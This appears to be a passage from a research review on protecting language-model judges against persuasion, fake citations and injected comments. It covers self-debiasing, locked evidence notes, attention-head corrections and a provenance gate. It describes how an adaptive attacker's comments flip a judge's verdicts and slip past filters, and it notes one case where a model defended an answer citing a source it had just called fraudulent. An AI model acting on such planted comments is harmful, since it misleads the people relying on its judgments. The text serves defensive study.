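Self-debiasing improved 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias across the seven biases in the study, but the warning worked better on citations for every judge. Of the 106 pairs Claude Opus 4.6 initially got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-debiasing corrected 28. In a typical failure, the model recognised that a citation was fabricated but still found no bias in its choice. For example, one question was what link Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed, and the right answer was that there is none. The model called the paper fraudulent in its analysis, but still defended the answer that cited it, describing that answer as a more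 direct response to the question.

These gains may overstate how much the judges improved, because the answer with citations was always the wrong one. A judge that distrusted every citation would have scored 100%, but would have been unfair to authors who cite real work. Yin and colleagues report that self-debiasing never turned a correct choice into a wrong one on this test, but the test couldn't detect excessive distrust. Adding pairs in which the right answer has a genuine citation would fix this. The paper also doesn't report accuracy on the original, unaltered pairs, so the judges might have got some of these questions wrong anyway.

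### Evidence before the verdict

A judge can also commit to its evidence before it compares anything. In May 2026, Tapwal and colleagues had five small open models write notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, and support each note with a quotation or reference. The models couldn't revise the notes and had to base their scores and final ranking on them. The study didn't test a different method, in which the judge works out its own answer before it reads a submission.

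The researchers then made one summary sound more confident without changing its facts. This moved 4% to 11% of all verdicts toward the confident summary with an ordinary prompt, depending on the model, but at most 2% with locked notes. With a third prompt that listed the same four criteria but didn't lock any notes, the shift grew to between 8% and 14%. Adding length without adding content had similar effects.

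Most of the experiments used pairs of summaries that said the same thing, so a judge that called every pair a tie would have looked perfectly resistant. Judges with locked notes declared ties in 82% to 94% of such pairs when they saw no labels. Those ties were correct, but they don't show that the judges could still recognise a better summary. Ties probably don't explain the whole improvement, since judges with the unlocked criteria also declared ties in 71% to 84% of these pairs and were still easy to sway. The unlocked version may have done badly because its published prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the models may not have worked through the criteria first.

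### New cues and attackers who adapt

Yin and colleagues conclude that their trained detector, RBD-8B, doesn't generalise reliably. It was trained on four kinds of bias, and its analyses lowered judges' accuracy in five of nine tests on three new kinds. But all five declines involved confident wording or formatting, and none exceeded 2.6 percentage points. On fake citations, also new to the detector, its analyses raised accuracy for all three judges, by 2.4 to 10.8 points. For authority cues, then, the results favour the view that training can carry over.

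Self-debiasing also helped less when the instructions didn't name the bias. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on fake citations rose from 78.8% to 80.8% when it was told to look for any systematic bias, and to 84.4% when it was told which bias to look for. Listing all seven biases worked as well as naming the right one, so listing the likely cues is worthwhile when an operator can identify them in advance.

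In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal processing. They studied four open models that answered factual multiple-choice questions correctly until a persuasive passage argued for a wrong option. They attribute the errors to attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it draws on. Some heads pick up keywords in the passage and change how the model represents the options. A few later heads then attend to the wrong option and copy it into the answer. To test this on Llama 3, they restored one later head's attention to what it had been without the passage. The probability of the right answer rose by 42 percentage points on average.

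They then trained a small correction to those later heads and left the rest of the model unchanged. Accuracy under persuasion rose by 12 to 41 points, depending on the model, and without persuasion, fewer than 5% of correct decisions changed. Corrections trained on randomly chosen heads in the same layers had almost no effect, which supports the researchers' account of where persuasion acts.

The correction did more damage on a second task, in which models chose the best of four web pages. When one page contained an instruction to favour a particular source, Sun and colleagues reduced the choice of that source by 29 to 47 points, but the correction also changed 18% to 32% of the choices when no page contained an instruction. The factual questions were unusually suited to this approach because the models had already learned the answers and the training only had to protect them. A model assessing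 an applicant has no stored answer to protect. The method also needs access to a model's weights, so it can't be used on hosted models such as Jev.

None of these tests of self-debiasing, locked notes or corrected heads let an attacker rewrite the text to get past the defence. The nearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who used Jev to filter out LEVER comments that it judged to reinterpret the question's rule. The filter blocked 49 of the 75 stored attacks. When LEVER could adapt, LEVER flipped 8 of 60 decisions with the filter and 21 without. The filter worked better than any of the prompt defences. It detected nearly all the comments that reinterpreted the rule, but six of the eight remaining successes relied on other kinds of argument. A judge trained to discount one kind of claim could also remain vulnerable to other kinds.

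### The Provenance Gate

Wang and colleagues designed the Provenance Gate so that nobody has to judge the comments at all. It uses the labels that an application already attaches to each entry, and it can involve three decisions by the same model:

- d_b, based on the original record alone
- d_n, based on the record, authorised updates and outside comments
- d_T, based on the record and authorised updates, without the outside comments

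The gate returns d_T. If d_n differs from d_T, the comments caused the difference, so the gate blocks the change and reports it. Without authorised updates, d_T equals d_b, which the application already has. Otherwise the gate needs one extra query to get d_T.

The gate needs to ask for d_T even when the decision stays the same after new entries arrive, because a hostile entry can work by preventing a change. Suppose the model has ruled that a library book was late. A librarian then corrects the record to show that staff scanned it on the due date, and a hostile commenter argues that the correction shouldn't count. If the comment works, the model still rules that the book was late. A gate that asked for d_T only after a change would make fewer model calls, but it would accept this ruling. The full gate runs the model again without the comment and gets "on time".

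The extra query also checks whether an authorised update changes the rule rather than the facts. If an update changes the decision and the model doesn't assign a probability of at least 0.5 to the rule being unchanged, a person reviews the case. A person also decides cases where the trusted answer falls exactly on a boundary.

The proof that outside comments cannot affect the result is short. Let s be the record, A the authorised updates, U the outside comments and q the question. The gate computes its output from

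M(s, q) and M(s + A, q)

where M is the model and the second query includes the check for rule changes. Replace U with any other set of comments, U′. Neither input contains U, so both answers stay the same, and so does the output. Only d_n can change, and the gate uses it only to decide whether to report an attempt. An attacker who knows exactly how the gate works gains nothing by rewording a comment.

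The proof assumes that identical requests get identical answers. Jev only approximately meets this condition, since repeating a request flipped 1.4% of its decisions. Because of this random variation, the gate could wrongly attribute a chance change to a comment, though the variation wouldn't let a commenter steer the result through wording. If each new comment triggered a fresh query, a commenter could also keep posting until a favorable answer came up by chance.

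The second assumption is that the application labels every source correctly. JevOut violates this assumption by inserting sentences into the record without a label, and the gate would treat those sentences as trusted. The gate would also trust a dishonest or compromised reviewer. The operator has to assign labels when text enters the system, because the gate can't recover them later.

The gate blocked all 75 stored attacks on Jev, reversing 74 and sending one to a person. It also blocked every stored attack on the five smaller models. But these results follow almost directly from the design, because every attack started from a case that the model had decided correctly without comments, and the gate returns that decision.

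Testing whether legitimate updates still get through the gate is more informative. Wang and colleagues wrote 18 records whose correct answers a program could calculate. Each record had one authorised change of fact, and the set had 42 unauthorised variants. The gate stopped every unauthorised variant on every model.

| Model | Unauthorised variants followed without the gate | Authorised changes blocked or sent to a person | Accuracy with the gate |
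|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 11.9% | 0% | 96.7% |
| laya | 56.2% | 0% | 95.7% |
| kev-0.8B | 46.2% | 45.5% | 70.3% |
| kev-4B | 7.1% | 0% | 80.0% |
| kev-9B | 0% | 0% | 75.0% |
| strands | 21.6% | 6.2% | 77.4% |

The smallest model, kev-0.8B, often mistook a change of fact for a change of rule, so people would have to review many valid updates. Jev's rate of zero is encouraging, but it comes from at most 18 updates, so the true rate could be as high as about 15%. kev-9B followed no unauthorised variants and accepted every valid update, but it was right only 75% of the time because of its own mistakes, which the gate can't prevent.

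The gate would also block honest corrections from unauthorised outsiders, including advice like that which corrected more than half of Jev's errors in *MM-SystemOneBias*.

### When the interested party wrote everything

The gate needs a trusted record to fall back on, which a résumé, essay or research paper often can't provide. If the employer labels the whole résumé as the record, the gate lets through every boast in it. This is a serious objection to the provenance view, and a better language model wouldn't resolve it.

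The employer can still build a trusted record by treating the résumé as a list of things to check. The university confirms the degree, the issuing body confirms the certificate, and a previous employer confirms the dates. Only confirmed entries go into the record. Barach recommends such checks but didn't test them.

A judge model can't tell which claims to discount by inspecting the claims alone. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested three Claude models on 24 events whose outcomes they couldn't know. The models committed to an answer 1.4% of the time without supporting data, and 40.3% of the time with a panel of data, whether that data was real or entirely false. The false figures were consistent with one another, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't have exposed them. With so few events, the true difference between real and false panels could be as large as 11 percentage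 points either way.

A model can help an employer check a document against a reliable source, if the employer has one. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash checked 260 AI-written outputs against the original résumé and lists of what the candidate had and hadn't done. It looked for invented details, inflated roles and missing qualifiers such as "basic". An employer has no such lists for a new applicant, and the original résumé is the document in doubt.

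Checking every claim would be expensive, but random checks may be enough to discourage lying. Suppose a false certificate is worth g to an applicant if it works and costs L if the employer discovers it. If the employer checks a share p of certificates and every check is accurate, lying stops paying when

pL > (1 − p)g, or p > g / (g + L)

If getting caught hurts an applicant four times as much as success helps, the employer has to check just over 20% of certificates to deter fakes. This works only if applicants know about the checks and have something to lose, such as the job. Self-praise is harder to deter because no office can confirm or refute it.

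The employer could remove self-praise before the résumé reaches the judge. A filter for evaluative language would delete the data engineer's claim to be outstanding and reduce the sentence about the gap to its dates and the statistics course, but it would leave the false certificate in place. None of the résumé or peer-review experiments described above tested such a filter, although screeners that extract fields before scoring already do something similar.

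Code offers some indirect evidence about removing claims, because software can reliably separate comments from the code that runs. In Moon and colleagues' experiment, a comment stating that the code was correct made judges accept more wrong Python programs, and deleting the comment would undo that increase. Prose is harder to clean because a sentence can state a fact and praise the writer at once. Separating the two would probably take another language model, which an attacker could also write text to mislead. A filter also can't restore unfavourable facts that the writer left out.

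Explicit criteria leave less room for framing. It is harder to argue about whether a candidate has "three years of paid work with databases," which mostly just needs checking, than about whether they have "relevant experience." Wang and colleagues recommend stating thresholds and defining the options because their most effective comments reinterpreted a criterion, but they didn't rerun the attack with clearer questions. They also cite research showing that Jev follows the names of options more than their definitions, so a careful definition under a vague name may not help much.

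*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) similarly advises operators to score named criteria and give the judge a reference answer where one exists, but this advice is not a test result. The evidence on criteria is mixed. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, a checklist made Jev harder to attack but another model easier to attack, and Tapwal and colleagues found that listing criteria without locking the evidence made judges easier to sway. Thresholds that a program can apply to confirmed facts look safer, because the model no longer decides whether an applicant meets them.

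### Running the work and asking people

Some submissions can be tested directly. A program passes or fails a test whatever its author says, and an employer can set applicants a task instead of relying on their descriptions of their skills. *ProofPatch* (2026) used software in this way to help decide whether mathematical statements written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, matched the ordinary-language originals.

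Adding the software's findings to a judge model's prompt barely changed its accuracy on the statements, which went from 84.5% to 84.0%. Letting the findings overrule the judge changed only seven of 1,487 verdicts. Five of those changes were improvements according to the answer key, and the other two were on statements that the key called faithful even though both are false when n = 0. On 143 graduate-level statements, the software flagged eight as unfaithful and was right about seven, while the judge flagged 78 and was right about 40. Such checks are worth following when they find an error, but they rarely found one here. Nobody in this test was trying to deceive the judge, and these checks usually can't be used on essays, which seldom contain anything to run.

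When these methods don't settle a case, the usual answer is human review, but the operator has to choose which cases to send. Sending Jev's low-confidence answers to a person would have caught 48 of LEVER's 75 stored attacks. It would also have flagged 56 of 216 decisions that were correct without any comments. When the attacker could adapt, LEVER still flipped 13 of 60 decisions without triggering a review, compared with 21 when there was no review rule.

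People also disagree with one another. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8, while three language models gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave 1 objected that the candidate had left out the decisive legal provision, but the one who gave 7 thought the answer implied it. One essay is too few to judge how common such gaps are. In this case, a written rule on whether candidates must name the provision would probably have helped as much as another examiner.

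A human reviewer can be swayed by the same claims as the model. The physicians in Tversky and Kahneman's cancer example were as susceptible to framing as the patients, so expertise alone isn't much protection. An employer could have the reviewer score the confirmed facts before reading the applicant's own account, then explain any change. The reviewer could still give weight to a good argument, and there would be a record of its influence, but none of the studies above tested this procedure.
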